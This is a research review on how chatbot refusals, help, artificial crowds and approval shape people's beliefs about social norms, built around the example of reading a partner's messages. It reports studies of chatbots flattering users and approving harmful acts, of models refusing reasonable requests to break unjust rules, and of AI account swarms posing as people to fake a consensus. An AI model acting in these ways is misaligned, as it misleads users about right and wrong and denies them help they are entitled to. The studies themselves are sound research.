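A chatbot would do the equivalent if it answered the request about a partner's messages by asking whether the phone is an iPhone or an Android. LLM chatbots don't have the older robots' separate stages for clarifying a command and checking whether it is acceptable, but they can still ask such a question. They also often just help, which is a clearer sign of willingness.

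A search found no similar experiment with current chatbots. The nearest is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), in which 53 people discussed moral scenarios, some of them with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to change their judgments. Their judgments became stricter or more lenient, as intended, and the shift was larger two weeks later. A chatbot that helps with a request or declines it may offer no argument, so the result doesn't show what people infer from the decision alone.

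To test that, an experiment would need a group that gets an irrelevant technical error from the chatbot, as well as the groups that get help or a refusal. Comparing each of those groups with the error group would show whether help makes the act seem more acceptable or refusal makes it seem less so. The cash box experiment could not show this.

### How the refusal is worded

Chatbots often refuse in moral language. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed a collection of refusals and found that they tend to begin with an apology and then make the moral stakes seem higher by advising the user on what is "important" and "not appropriate". Li and colleagues likewise found that refusals were mostly explicit and strongly judgmental. The models softened them mainly by offering or providing a safer alternative, and less by protecting the user's feelings. In the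 running example, the alternative might be advice on how to raise a suspicion with a partner.

Two robot studies suggest that a sterner refusal does not make an act seem worse. For *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams had 58 people watch the robot Pepper teach two students to play Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper responded either with a mild question about whether the student should be asking this or with a rebuke that called the request wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

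The rebuke seemed harsher, and it made the robot less likeable when the student had only wanted a hint. But how permissible participants thought it would be for the robot to comply depended on the request, not on the wording of the reply. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this is because neither reply implied that the robot was willing. If they are right, an AI's apparent willingness affects these judgments more than the sternness of its refusal.

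A larger experiment gave a similar result. *We Don't Ask Such Things*, by Mott, Smith and colleagues, repeated a laboratory study of only 31 university students with 200 people online. In the videos, someone waits until a colleague leaves the room and then makes one of four improper requests to a robot, ranging from tampering with the colleague's payment code to playing a prank. The robot replies in one of four styles: blunt, friendly and informal, formal with reference to rules, or hinting.

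| Style of reply | Wrongness of the request | Effectiveness of the reply | Appropriateness of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.24 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Friendly and informal | 5.13 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Formal, citing rules | 5.10 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Hinting | 4.97 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

Participants thought the two direct styles (blunt and formal) were more likely to be effective, and the formal style was the most appropriate. The wording made almost no difference to how wrong they thought the request was, and the statistical analysis gave odds of about 17 to 1 against an effect. Average wrongness ratings varied widely between requests, from 3.57 for the prank to 6.52 for tampering with the payment code, on a scale from 1 to 7. One explanation for the lack of effect is that most people already had a firm opinion about cheating a colleague out of money. The finding may not hold for acts people are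 less sure about. Every reply was some kind of objection, so the study can't show what would have happened if the robot had agreed.

#### What users think of refusals

An AI's wording affects what people think of it. Wester and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared several styles of refusal and found that users disliked a brief one that gave no reason. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people who saw replies ranging from a flat refusal to full help. The researchers gave every participant a motive for each request, harmless for some requests and harmful for others. A person asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material that could offend someone.

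Participants preferred full help even when the motive was harmful, and the motive made hardly any difference to their ratings. They rated partial compliance next best, which is Zheng and colleagues' term for a vague reply that gives general information without explicitly refusing. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

Partial compliance could give users very little evidence of disapproval. Someone who asks how to read a partner's messages and receives general remarks about phone security and trust may not notice that the chatbot has declined. A flat refusal on moral grounds is clearer but more annoying, and an annoyed user may decide that the chatbot is wrong about what other people think. Zheng and colleagues measured participants' frustration and satisfaction, and whether they thought the chatbot had behaved appropriately. The study did not measure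 changes in participants' own views of the requested act or in their beliefs about other people's views.

### Following a rule from ChatGPT

People might treat an AI's rules as less binding than a person's, or as weaker evidence of what others expect. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, tested both possibilities with 977 Americans. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents each, which disappeared one per second until the participant pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait to press it until a minus sign changed to a plus sign, which happened after 12 seconds. The rule was not enforced, and following it cost the participant $1.20 and helped nobody.

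Half the participants learned that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had chosen the rule, and the other half learned that another user of the recruitment site had. This was true in a sense, because when Suri and colleagues put the choice to ChatGPT 100 times, it chose to impose the rule 45 times. Of the people who faced the same choice, 28% imposed it.

The compliance rate was 64.3% for the rule attributed to ChatGPT and 63.9% for the rule attributed to a person. With samples of this size, Suri and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than about 7 percentage points in either direction.

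The study also measured beliefs about other people, which the robot studies did not. Participants guessed what share of others had followed the rule and earned more for accurate guesses. The average guess was 68% for ChatGPT's rule and 67% for the person's. Participants also rated how socially appropriate others would consider following or breaking the rule, and were paid for matching the most common answer. These ratings did not differ detectably between the two groups either.

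Participants did feel less close to ChatGPT than to another user of the site, with average ratings of 3.9 and 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 11. Whether ChatGPT or a person had set their rule, participants who felt closer to the rule-setter expected more people to follow the rule and disapproved more of breaking it. Since closeness was not randomly assigned, this may reflect a general tendency in some people both to feel close to others and to respect rules.

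Suri and colleagues also asked participants whether they would follow the rule if different shares of other people disapproved of breaking it, and some answers determined real payments. When at most a fifth of others disapproved, about 44% of participants in both groups said they would follow it. When more than four-fifths disapproved, 74% said they would follow ChatGPT's rule and 80% the person's. More than a third of participants became more willing to comply as disapproval rose, which is the conditional preference in Bicchieri's definition. Roughly as many would follow the rule whatever others thought, and about a sixth would never follow it.

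The experiment does not show that ChatGPT has the authority of a person in everyday life. In related experiments by the same researchers, compliance was also much the same whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally, an opponent or a stranger. Participants may follow instructions in a study whoever wrote them. The experiment had no group without a rule, so it cannot show how much the rule itself changed behaviour or beliefs. People are also unlikely to have a prior opinion about waiting for a plus sign, so the result may not apply to matters on which most already have one, such as reading a partner's messages.

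### How much a refusal should change a belief

Even if users treat refusals as evidence that people disapprove of something, that evidence may be weak. A refusal is informative only to the extent that the chatbot is more likely to refuse things people disapprove of than things they accept. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the ratio of those two likelihoods determines how much a refusal should change the odds that people disapprove.

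Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that most people disapprove of reading a partner's messages. The user also thinks that the chatbot would refuse with a probability of 0.9 if most people disapproved and 0.5 if they did not. Imagine 100 such situations:

1. In 60 of them most people disapprove, and the chatbot refuses in 54 (0.9 × 60).
2. In the other 40 most people do not disapprove, and the chatbot refuses in 20 (0.5 × 40).
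3. That makes 74 refusals, and in 54 of them most people disapprove. After a refusal, the user should therefore be 54/74, or 73%, sure that most people disapprove.

Now suppose the chatbot refuses much that people find acceptable, so the second probability is 0.8. It would then refuse in 32 of the 40 situations in which most people do not disapprove, bringing the total to 86 refusals. Most people would disapprove in 54 of those 86 cases, or 63%, so the user would learn almost nothing from a refusal.

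Both results follow from the ratio of the two probabilities. Writing D for "most people disapprove" and R for "the chatbot refuses", the rule is:

P(D given R) / P(not D given R) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(R given D) / P(R given not D)]

The starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. In the first case the refusal multiplies them by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and in the second by only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots refuse many requests that people would accept. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 configurations of language models on requests for help breaking rules. Some of the rules were fair. Others came from an illegitimate authority, were unjust or absurd, were applied unfairly, or had a justified exception in the user's case. The researchers used automated checks to keep cases where a reasonable person would immediately see the problem with the rule. The models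 helped with 4.2% of the requests to break fair rules and 24.6% of the requests to break the others, and refused or deflected the rest. More than half of the replies about the second group of rules engaged with the problem, but the models usually still declined to help.

If these figures applied to the user's question, a refusal would raise the probability of disapproval from 60% to 66%. They are only a rough stand-in, because whether a rule is fair is a different question from whether most people disapprove of breaking it, and an AI system wrote the cases. But the same calculation can be done for a chatbot that helps:

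| Chance of refusal if most people disapprove | Chance of refusal if they do not | Belief after a refusal | Belief after help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 73% | 23% |
| 90% | 80% | 63% | 43% |
| 96% | 75% | 66% | 20% |

In all three cases, help should change the user's belief more than a refusal does. Users learn little when a chatbot that refuses most requests refuses again, but they learn more when it helps, because they didn't expect it to. If users reason roughly this way, a cautious chatbot's occasional help with snooping could weaken the perceived norm more than each refusal strengthens it.

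Users could also misjudge how cautious the chatbot is. Suppose most people do not disapprove, and the chatbot refuses 80% of the time, but users think it would refuse only 50% of the time in that situation. Users start out 60% confident that most people disapprove. The 80% who are refused become 73% confident, and the 20% who get help drop to 23%. Average confidence in this false belief therefore rises to 63%. If users knew the true refusal rate, it would fall slightly, to 59%. The effect is small, but it pushes the average belief the wrong way as long as the misunderstanding lasts.

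#### Why repeated refusals add little

A user who asks five times and is refused each time may see this as overwhelming evidence of disapproval. It would be if each refusal were an independent judgment, since multiplying the starting odds by 1.8 for each refusal would raise the probability of disapproval from 60% to 97%.

But the refusals are not independent when they come from the same model under the same company policy. If the company has decided that its chatbot will never help with reading other people's messages, the first refusal reveals that decision, and the second would follow whatever most people think. The second refusal therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the user's estimate should stay at 73%. In practice replies vary a little, so another refusal might be weak evidence. If, after the first one, the chance of a second were 98% when most people disapprove and 95% when they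 do not, the probability would rise from 73% to only 74%.

When five tellers at the same bank branch refuse a transaction, customers learn about the bank's rules, but asking a sixth teller will not tell them what the public thinks of those rules. Asking a different bank might tell them more. Similarly, a refusal from another company's chatbot would be better evidence of public opinion than another refusal from the same one. It would still be weaker evidence than a fully separate opinion, because the two companies may have trained their models on similar text and worry about the same lawsuits. Five friends who each dislike the idea of snooping would be more informative, particularly if they formed their opinions separately, and the user would also have to face their disapproval.

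The same problem arises between users. When one policy governs replies to millions of people, each person may reasonably treat a first refusal as new evidence. If two friends then discuss their refusals, each may count the other's as a second opinion, although both come from the same decision. To avoid this, they would need to know that the replies had a common source, and to ask each other what they themselves think about reading a partner's messages.

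## What chatbots say or simulate about other people

A user has to guess why a chatbot refused a request before the refusal can tell them anything about other people. If the chatbot says that "many couples do this", the user only has to decide whether to believe it. AI can also suggest that a view is common without saying so, by filling a conversation or a website with artificial people who all seem to agree. Norm messages on cards and in letters have an average effect close to zero, but the same information might have more influence in a conversation.

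### Advice in a colleague's name

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, compared ways of presenting a chatbot's advice to 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. These women, known as ASHAs, advise families on matters such as vaccination and childbirth. In August 2024 the researchers showed them mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same medical information in different terms. On when to give the BCG vaccine, for example:

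- the neutral chatbot stated the answer;
- the statistical chatbot said that 84% of ASHAs in the area did it this way;
- the colleague chatbot attributed the advice to Radhika, an ASHA in the area;
- the official chatbot cited Health Department guidelines.

The workers first chose between pairs of chatbots. They then read sample exchanges and said whether they would follow the advice, about half of which was wrong. Some questions were routine, while others were contested, meaning the official answer was hard to apply locally, as when a family opposes a mother's wish to give birth in a health facility.

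| Chatbot | Share of comparisons won | Correct advice followed (routine / contested) | Wrong advice followed (routine / contested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 36% | 82% / 86% | 56% / 53% |
| Statistical | 59% | 87% / 71% | 57% / 80% |
| Colleague | 87% | 75% / 94% | 90% / 100% |
| Official | 18% | 91% / 89% | 9% / 7% |

The workers liked the colleague chatbot best and followed nearly all its advice, right or wrong. They liked the official chatbot least but rejected almost all its wrong advice. These percentages are rough because each is based on 11 to 21 answers, and the official chatbot's 9% is one answer out of 11. But the gap of 80 to 90 points between the two chatbots is too large to be due to chance.

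In interviews, one worker said the official style made her slow down and compare the advice with what she knew. Another had read that a colleague advised against giving a missed vaccine later. She had never heard of this, but supposed it was an update she hadn't been trained on. A simpler explanation may also be that the workers had learned the official guidelines in training, so they could recognise a false claim about them but could not check what a colleague had said.

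Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that norm messages may work better in a chat because they seem to come from a peer. But nobody in the study had a conversation, and the workers only said what they would do. The study also didn't measure perceived norms. A worker might follow a colleague's example because the colleague knows the local families, without feeling that other ASHAs expect it of her.

If the result carries over to relationship advice, a story about one person could influence users more than an accurate percentage. For example, a chatbot might say that Anna checked her boyfriend's phone and was glad she did, even though Anna is only one person and may be made up.

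### How well LLMs know what people think

LLMs estimate American norms quite well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* tested GPT-4.5 on how appropriate Americans would consider 555 combinations of behaviour and place, such as crying on a bus. Its estimates were closer to the average rating than those of any of the 555 participants. The comparison favours the model, because it was predicting the average while participants were giving their own ratings. GPT-4.5 also made some large errors. On a scale from 0 to 9, it estimated 2.7 for reading in church, but the average rating was 6.4, perhaps because participants were thinking of hymn books. Different models' errors were correlated, so a user who checks one chatbot against another may get the same wrong answer from both.

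The models do much worse at comparing countries. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used ratings of 150 everyday scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They asked four models released in 2025 and early 2026 to estimate each society's average rating. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. The models were also poor at judging which societies were more permissive, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33 between estimates and survey results, where 1 would be perfect. They did better on kissing and flirting, possibly because people write more about cultural differences in these behaviors. Asking in the local language helped only a little.

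All four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable, on average, than the survey participants did. When the question named no country, three models gave answers closest to their own answers about the United States, and for the fourth model the United States was second closest. These no-country answers were not especially close to what Americans had said. A user in Algeria who asks whether "most people" would read a partner's messages may therefore get an answer based on an inaccurate picture of Americans.

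The survey participants were mostly students and were not representative of their countries. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its accuracy barely improved, so the choice of participants probably doesn't explain the errors.

Models can also miss differences of opinion within a country. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, found that models simulating American and Chinese opinion tended to give a single view to a whole demographic group. The models in *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) predicted that people would punish norm violations more readily than people said they would. So a chatbot could be right that most of a user's friends disapprove of snooping, but overstate how much they agree and how harshly they would react.

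### How an estimate can correct a group or mislead it

People often misjudge public opinion badly enough that even a rough estimate would help. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) cites a survey of 125 countries in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to address climate change, but respondents thought, on average, that only 43% were. A chatbot that reported the 69% could correct this pluralistic ignorance, much as the survey figures did for the men in Riyadh.

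But a chatbot could report the 43% instead of the share of people actually willing to pay. Much of what people write describes what they suppose others think, and a model trained on it could learn their misperceptions. Powdthavee and Geiger tested whether four models could predict these misperceptions. They gave the models each country's name and statistics, including the share of people actually willing to pay. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates of what people believed about others were wrong by about 5 percentage points on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about 15. The models were less accurate for poorer countries and those with less internet access. So some models can distinguish what people think from what others believe they think, at least when given the survey result. Ordinary users don't provide that result when they ask whether people care about climate change.

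A slightly wrong estimate can make individuals more accurate and still mislead the group. Suppose 30% of the couples in a town think it acceptable to read a partner's messages, and five friends guess 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. A chatbot tells each of them that the figure is 40%, and each moves halfway towards it:

| | Guesses | Average guess | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 12 points |
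| After | 25, 30, 35, 40, 45 | 35 | 7 points |

The typical friend is now closer to the truth, but the average guess has gone from correct to 5 points too high. The friends' original, separate mistakes cancelled out, whereas the chatbot's mistake is the same for everyone. If the chatbot were further off and people trusted it more, most of the town could wrongly believe that most couples approve of snooping.

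Such a belief can last. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes how college students' mistaken ideas about their peers kept a drinking culture going even though many were privately uncomfortable with it. Friends who dislike snooping may likewise keep quiet if they think they are in the minority, so nobody hears the objections that would correct the chatbot's figure.

### Groups of AI agents

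People can also learn a norm by watching a group. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched another in length after several people working for Asch all gave the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), participants went along with the group about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. In a 1990 version, the rate was 58% when the group seemed to be the participant's own and 8% when it was made up of outsiders.

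#### Five agents and a donation

Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, tried something similar with AI. Twenty-nine people read about the charity Save the Children and chose how much of their $5 payment to give. They then discussed the donation in a group chat with five AI agents and chose again. Some participants had agents similar to them in age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, while the others had agents who differed from them.

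Average donations rose from $0.23 to $1.04 with similar agents and from $0.16 to $0.38 with different ones. On seven-point scales, participants with similar agents also reported stronger descriptive norms (6.21 versus 5.31) and injunctive norms (6.50 versus 5.35). One participant explained, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

There is only weak evidence that artificial people can create a norm, or that they do it better if they resemble the user.

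The groups were very small. Eight of the 13 people with similar agents gave more the second time, compared with four of the 16 with different agents. Feng and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to groups this size, gives a p-value of about 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 13 people gave about $10.50 more in total, so one or two generous participants could account for much of the increase. Each group also began with 17 people, but the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks, four from the similar-agent group and one from the other.

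The study had no control group that made both choices without meeting agents. Some people might have given more anyway, because they had spent half an hour thinking about children in need or because a researcher asked them a second time.

The agents also argued for donating, so participants may have given more because the arguments were good. Comparing similar and different agents partly addresses this problem, since both sets argued for the charity, but it can't show how much of either increase came from the agents' apparent agreement.

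The questions about norms were about the group in the chat, so participants who reported a strong norm may have been describing the five agents accurately, without changing their view of what people outside the experiment do.

#### Larger studies

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same whether one agent made them all or several took turns, so a difference between the groups would come from the number of agents.

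People who interacted with three agents that disagreed with them moved about 0.5 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while those who interacted with one such agent moved slightly away from it. Five agents were not clearly more persuasive than three. The result held for only one of the two topics. Participants gave their own opinions, so the study found a change in personal attitudes but didn't measure perceived norms.

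Opinions on moral and political questions may be harder to influence in this way than opinions on factual ones. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people chat with three agents, all of which disagreed with the participant in one condition. On factual statements, opinions changed most and fastest when the agents were unanimous. On questions of value, the changes were smaller and less consistent. Some participants thought the agents sounded scripted and became more attached to their original view. In another condition, two agents began on the participant's side and switched over one at a time. By the end, these participants had become more confident than those who faced a single steady dissenter, as if they had taken the agents' switches as new evidence.

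Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, also studied questions with right answers. In their experiments, 348 people predicted, for example, whether someone earned more than $50,000 or wanted a second date, with help from panels of one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time. High agreement among the AIs led people to rely on them too much, and a single dissenter weakened this effect, as in Asch's experiments. Following several advisers who agree is often sensible when a question has a right answer, but less obviously so when the question is whether reading a partner's messages is acceptable.

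The reasons given for an answer may matter more than the number of people who give it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants answered on a video call with six people who all gave the same unpopular answers. Others heard those answers from what they believed was a single AI system, with or without a brief justification. On the study's index, where a lower score means more conformity, the averages were 1.12 with six people, 1.23 with an AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with an AI that gave none. The AI that gave reasons thus produced nearly as much conformity as six people, which suggests that the agents' arguments could explain much of the effect in the donation study.

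Experiments on whether people conform to groups of robots have had mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one Asch-style study that found no significant conformity and another that did. In a further experiment, children went along with the robots but adults tended to resist.

### Faking a consensus

All these groups were small, and participants in most of the studies knew they were dealing with AI. Someone trying to manipulate a norm would hide the AI's involvement. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of malicious AI swarms, which are networks of AI-controlled accounts that pose as separate people. The accounts have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different voices, and adapt to how people respond, with little human supervision. Older networks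 of automated accounts often posted near-identical messages, which made them easier to detect.

A swarm could create what the article calls a synthetic consensus. The accounts would introduce the same view into many communities and like one another's posts to make it seem widely supported. They could target either kind of perceived norm. In an online forum about relationships, fifty accounts describing how they had read a partner's messages would raise the perceived descriptive norm. If the same accounts congratulated a real user for doing so, they would affect the perceived injunctive norm. In politics the injunctive norm is probably the main target, because the aim is usually to make a view look popular and safe to express.

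#### What has happened so far

There is more evidence for the individual parts of this threat than for the threat as a whole. Schroeder and colleagues report that deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images, appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network seems to be aimed mainly at software that collects text for training LLMs. If this works, a chatbot that wasn't built to deceive could still present a faked consensus as real when a user asks what most people think.

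Large-scale AI swarms that change what a population believes about itself are still a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments act. The best-studied campaign they cite gives some reason to doubt the forecast. In 2016, people working for Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a network of fake Twitter accounts. One percent of users saw 70% of the network's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or voter turnout.

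Schroeder and colleagues argue that human labour limited such campaigns and that AI removes the limit. That is plausible for writing posts and tailoring them to each community, but scarce attention also limited campaigns, and publishing far more posts will not necessarily reach proportionally more people. Still, the 2016 result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because it concerns opinions and turnout rather than perceived norms. A campaign could make a fringe view seem common without converting anybody to it.

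*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later work by the same first author, covers the risks for democracy and development in Africa, where the threat has been studied less.

The defences proposed in the *Science* article mostly concern who is posting rather than whether the posts are true. Platforms could look for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too coordinated to be independent, label suspicious posts, and let people prove they are human without giving their names. Detection is difficult because real campaigns also coordinate. A few hundred parents who share a template letter about their children's school can look much like a swarm.

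### When users know the crowd is artificial

Once users know that a crowd is artificial, it should lose most of its value to them as evidence about people. Five agents running on one model provide little more evidence than one agent does, just as repeated refusals from one chatbot add little to the first. Agents that an operator has instructed to agree provide no evidence of what anyone thinks. But a user who mistakes the agents for human strangers may reasonably count each one as a separate person's opinion.

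Yet participants in both the donation study and Song's study knew they were interacting with AI, and some in the donation study still felt pressure to give. One possible reason is that an argument can persuade people regardless of who makes it. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which conversations with an LLM weakened belief in conspiracy theories whether or not participants thought their partner was human. Another possible reason is that people respond to social cues out of habit. If habit were the whole explanation, more human-like agents should exert more pressure, but in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments a human-like presentation made no difference on average.

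None of these studies tested the same artificial crowd with and without an AI label. To do so, researchers could show everyone identical AI-written posts about reading a partner's messages and tell only half of them that AI wrote the posts. They would then ask everyone to estimate how many adults in a hundred approve of snooping. If the unlabelled posts changed the estimates and the labelled ones didn't, the label would protect people from the posts' influence. The researchers could then tell the other half that AI wrote the posts and ask again, to see whether their estimates stay changed.

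Most people online know that some accounts are fake but can't tell which. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) put participants in this position by telling them that their group might include an AI. The AI gave accurate information, and people's beliefs became more accurate. A dishonest AI might have had as much influence in the other direction, but the study didn't test this.

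Suspicion of bots also does harm, because it extends to real people. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may even welcome having their bots exposed, since it leaves everyone less sure whom to believe. Someone who wrongly thinks that most of their neighbours approve of snooping might read a hundred sincere objections to it, decide that bots wrote them, and keep their mistaken belief.

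## When the AI approves of what the user did

Users often consult a chatbot after they have acted. Someone who has read a partner's messages, for example, may describe the resulting quarrel and ask whether they were wrong. If the chatbot replies that anyone would have been worried, it is judging the user's conduct, apparently as an outsider with no stake in the quarrel. By contrast, a chatbot that explains how to unlock a phone only carries out a request, and the user has to guess whether its help implies approval.

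Chatbots tend to judge users favourably. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the case deserves. It is easy to measure when a user makes a factual claim, because researchers know the right answer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) points out that personal problems often have no right answer. For these, researchers compare chatbots' verdicts with people's, or check whether a chatbot sides with both parties to the same quarrel.

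### Why chatbots agree

The usual explanation is that people reward agreement when they rate replies. Developers typically train a chatbot in three stages:

1. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies to questions and instructions.
3. In preference training, people compare pairs of replies, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer.

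Suppose raters see two equally well-written replies about the partner's messages, and 55% prefer the one that says the user did nothing wrong. Over many such comparisons, the third stage of training would push the model towards approval, even if no rater wanted the model to flatter users.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three models whose developers had published a copy from each training stage. On a benchmark made up largely of personal advice, the sycophancy rate was 41 to 53% after pre-training and 75 to 84% after fine-tuning. Preference training then changed it by at most 4 percentage points. Across all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, preference training increased sycophancy in only four.

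Most of the sycophancy in these models, then, came from earlier stages. But the models were small, and the balance may be different in large commercial ones. Ratings could also have had an indirect effect if some of the example replies came from older chatbots that had learned to please raters.

### How often chatbots approve

The best-known measurements come from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. They tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on three sets of material, and counted how often a reply approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

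| Material | Items | Approval by people | Average approval by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts about conflicts in which the community blamed the writer | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about potentially harmful acts | 6,560 | Not measured | 47% |

The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did, which is a gap in percentage points. On the general requests, the models approved more than twice as often as people, according to the detailed results in a preprint of the same title that Cheng, Lee and colleagues posted in 2025.

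These percentages cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, and most replies did neither. When all replies to the general requests are counted, GPT-5 explicitly approved in 39%, compared with 12% for people. Nine of the 11 models still approved more often than people did on this count. The 0% for the Reddit posts is because Cheng and colleagues selected posts whose writers the community had blamed.

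Approval of the harmful acts, which included invasions of privacy, varied by model, from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek's.

#### Friends take sides too

Most of the human replies came from Reddit, where people often criticise strangers. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, criticise this comparison, citing evidence that people's advice also leans towards the asker's existing view. They asked participants how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

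In 87% of conversations, ChatGPT affirmed what the person wanted to do, compared with 47% for human advisers. The gap therefore remains large even when the humans are not on Reddit, but these advisers were strangers discussing a donation. A close friend hearing about a quarrel might be more likely to take the person's side. Both human and AI advisers almost never challenged anyone outright.

ChatGPT seems to have adapted to the people it advised. When the researchers asked it to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity every time. In the conversations, it suggested an average of about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Final donations did not differ significantly between the three groups, so more agreement did not detectably change how much people gave.

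#### Newer models

Models tested in 2026 were still sycophantic, but the degree varied with the model and how people used it. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They sent the same Reddit conflicts to each through its consumer website and its API, the connection that programmers and most researchers use. The websites were generally more sycophantic, so much of the research may understate what ordinary users see.

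One of their tests described the same conflict from each side and counted how often a model cleared both people. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on this test, clearing both in 82% of pairs through the API but 43% on the website. *SyPS* (2026) found that models also respond to cues in the user's wording, such as confidence, distress or a wish for validation, which a neutrally worded test would miss.

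Companies can reduce the problem. Anthropic, which makes Claude, used an automatic classifier to examine real conversations from March and April 2026 in which users sought personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships, as quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). Anthropic reports that a later model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. These percentages are not comparable with the 87% in the *Science* paper, because the classifier used a different definition and many of the users may have deserved support.

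### What approval does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from Reddit posts whose writers other users had blamed. In one, a man tells his family about his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior in the conflict, without knowing how Reddit users had judged it. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether it supposedly came from a person or an AI.

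The third experiment used participants' own conflicts, such as upsetting a partner by secretly going to an ex's art show. Each participant discussed the conflict for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the average rating after approval minus the average after disapproval.

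| Experiment | Participants | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The smaller effects in the live chat are probably the better guide to everyday use, because participants knew the other person and already had a view of what had happened. A warm tone made no detectable difference to either rating. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after the AI disapproved, compared with 50% after it approved.

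#### The missing neutral reply

These experiments cannot show how much of the difference came from approval. In the live chat, participants' average rating of how much they were in the right was about 5.2 after approval and 4.2 after disapproval. If they would have rated themselves 5.2 without any advice, the whole difference came from disapproval making them doubt themselves, whereas if they would have said 4.2, it all came from approval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

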